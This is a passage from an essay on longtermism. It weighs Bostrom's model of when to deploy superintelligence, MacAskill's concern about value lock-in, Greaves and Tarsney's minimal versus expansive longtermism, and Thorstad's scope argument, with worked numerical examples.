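This holds for any risk below about 97%, assuming that superintelligence would end ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once.

The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching. If people can wait, they should keep waiting while AI is becoming safer quickly enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is at most a few years, because a long wait is unnecessary when safety improves very quickly and pointless when it improves very slowly. He expects safety to improve fastest once researchers can study a finished system, so the best plan is often to build one quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

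His model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It uses a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which gives the right average lifespan but too many deaths early on. At 170,000 deaths a day, the actual rate is about 1 in 130. Suppose the risk from launching now is 20%. Ignoring the small value of the extra year before launch, waiting another year is worthwhile in his model if it cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points. At the actual death rate, a cut of about 0.6 points is enough.

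Present people don't all have the same interests either. Old and sick people gain most from an early launch because they may not survive a delay, while young and healthy people can more safely wait. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few per cent, but selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater ones. This is worrying if a few company leaders make the decision.

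Bostrom doesn't treat his results as policy advice. A badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up until progress resumed explosively. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he said he would neither argue that the person-affecting stance is correct nor endorse it all things considered.

In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill had already warned that people who learned how important AI was without becoming longtermists might decide that its benefits to them outweighed a small risk, and try to speed it up. The case from present lives, which gives people a reason to make AI safer, can therefore also give them a reason to develop it faster.

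### How well people live after survival

MacAskill also worried that people would solve the alignment problem and then use AI to lock in bad values. He thought the future lost a large part of its expected value this way, and that a campaign about extinction would not address that loss.

People alive today have some stake in this too. If a global dictatorship would make the remaining 40 years of everyone's life half as good, preventing it would be worth as much as saving half the world's population. If spending $1 billion made the dictatorship 0.01 percentage points less likely, the expected benefit would equal saving 400,000 lives, at $2,500 each. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that benefits to people alive today can also be a reason to prevent outcomes other than extinction.

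An argument from the interests of present people covers only the harm that they would experience. If a regime ruled mildly for a century and then became cruel for a million years, the cruelty would not count. Present people also have little to gain from fair rules about who may own distant stars, or from good treatment of digital minds that nobody will create for centuries. Longtermism is therefore needed to justify much effort now on many of the choices that make an intelligence explosion important to MacAskill and Moorhouse.

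Longer lives would narrow this gap. Someone who expects to live for 1,400 years has a selfish reason to care which institutions exist in a thousand years. If Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do for medicine, present people's interests extend much further into the future than they seem to. But 1,400 years is still a small part of a million-year future.

### Reforms that help only later generations

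The long-run trajectory argument has no similar fallback. If a reform does most of its good after a thousand years, nobody alive today will receive most of the benefit. Some reforms also help people soon, as the abolition of slavery did, but without longtermism those early benefits have to justify the reform by themselves.

We can see the difference in the earlier example of a reform that costs $1 billion and saves 1,000 lives a year for as long as it exists. If it has a 1% chance of disappearing each year, it saves about 63,000 lives in its first century, at $16,000 each. If the chance is 0.01%, it saves a hundred times as many lives in total, but only about 99,500 in the first century, at $10,000 each. Making the reform more durable therefore multiplies its value by a hundred for a longtermist, but only by about 1.6 for someone who counts just the next century and who would still save more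 lives per dollar with bednets.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two forms of strong longtermism by how much they ask of people.

| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What helps the far future | Perhaps only work that aims directly at existential risks from technology | A very wide variety of actions |
| Which decisions it governs | Those of philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
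| How much spending it supports | Perhaps less than 2% of world output | Possibly more than 50%, for at least several decades |

A person could accept the expansive answer in one row and the minimal answer in another. Greaves and Tarsney think the arguments for the expansive form are much more speculative. They add that if reducing risks from technology is the only way to help the far future, saying that these risks matter most is more informative than calling the view longtermism. Alexander's preference for talking about existential risk makes most sense if the minimal form is true.

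The inflection-point argument mainly supports the minimal form of longtermism. It implies that a few people, such as AI researchers and legislators, face unusually important choices over a limited period, but it doesn't make the far future relevant to everyday decisions. It could support a broader form if an intelligence explosion would settle many questions besides survival. Teachers, parents and officials all influence what later people believe, so the trajectory argument would also support a broader form if that influence lasted and was beneficial, but the evidence for this is weak.

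In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that far-future effects dominate fewer decisions than longtermists suppose. He disputes the claim that the best option has expected long-term benefits that are close to the highest available and larger than the short-term effects of any alternative. He argues that this is often false because large long-term effects may be very improbable, possible long-term benefits and harms may cancel out in expectation, and people may be unaware of the best options.

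He calls the first of these rapid diminution, meaning that the probability of an effect falls faster than its size grows. Suppose an action's long-term effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance of saving more than 50 lives is then less than one in a million, and the chance of saving billions is too small to affect the average. Thorstad doesn't claim that this distribution always applies, but he thinks research on historical persistence shows that few actions have large lasting effects.

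A near inflection point would be an exception for some people, because a small action could then have an enormous effect. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of changing a permanent outcome worth 10^14 lives adds 100,000 lives to an action's expected value. We can accept Thorstad's view of most decisions and still think that a few people have such a chance, in which case the disagreement is about who they are.

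His own example of a decision that longtermism might have governed is the US Congress's choice to fund the Spaceguard asteroid survey. (He puts its cost at about $7 per future life if there will be 10^13 future lives. The inputs he gives in the preprint actually produce about $42,000, which is worse than bednets, though the survey wins easily if the future is much larger.)

### People before and after an inflection point

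Most people in history had no opportunity comparable to the asteroid survey. A farmer in 1500 could have cared about future generations as much as any modern longtermist without knowing of any way to help people a million years later. If the farmer had started a reform that had a 1% chance of disappearing each year, it would have had less than a 1% chance of lasting until today. People in 1500 could therefore have been right to care about the far future even though strong longtermism was false for nearly everything they did.

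The same could happen after an inflection point. If that period settled everything important about the far future, nobody could improve it afterwards, however much or little people had already spent on it, and people would then do the most good by helping their contemporaries. If this happened soon, it would contradict the expansive claim that the far future will keep dominating our choices for at least several decades, even if people devote more than half of world output to it.

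Even if an intelligence explosion settled nine-tenths of what was at stake in a future of 10^14 lives, the remaining tenth would be worth 10^13 lives, more than a thousand times the present population. Later people could therefore have good reason to be longtermists, but to affect what remained they would need another inflection point or a reform that lasted on its own.
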